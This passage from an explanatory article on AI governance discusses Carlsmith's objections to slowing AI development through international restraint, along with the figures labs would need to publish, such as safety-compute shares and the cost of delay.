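Carlsmith is most concerned that international restraint could concentrate power by bringing AI development under central control, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. A badly run slowdown could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. And progress that builds up during a pause could later arrive all at once, before society has adapted.

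Restraint may also be hard to enforce. Governments can track large amounts of compute more easily than new algorithms, and as algorithms improve, people can do more with the compute that governments don't control. Carlsmith distinguishes only stopping development from a system that also supports safety research and approves further steps when they are safe. Such a system is more useful but harder to set up, because countries might have to share sensitive technology to judge one another's models.

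These are strong objections to particular ways of slowing down, especially international ones. They are weaker against a monitor or a two-week wait inside one lab, which delays benefits only slightly and gives no government new powers. Carlsmith thinks there is a strong case for at least building the ability to slow down, so that people can use it if the evidence of danger grows.

### What developers would have to publish

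Gan says researchers would need four measures to test his predictions about compute: compute used for research, compute used by customers or left idle, the rate of capability progress, and how much particular safety work reduces the assessed risk. Anthropic manages its compute as a single pool and does not assess it by individual workload. Its estimate that safety work used about 6 per cent of research compute came from best-effort labels for one week in 2026.

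Some spending would be hard to classify even with better labels, because some safety research also makes models more capable. If a lab counted all of that work as safety spending, it would overstate the cost of its constraints. A regulator would also need figures for the whole lab, since a lab can move compute out of a restricted project, as OpenAI did in August.

The two-developer game needs other numbers, such as how much a month's delay reduces a lab's chance of leading the market. A lab could begin to estimate this from its sales records by checking how many customers left when a rival released a better model a few weeks before it did. The lab would also have to publish how much risk it thinks each constraint prevents. Without that estimate, outsiders can't tell whether a lab dropped a constraint because it thought the danger was small or because it feared falling behind.
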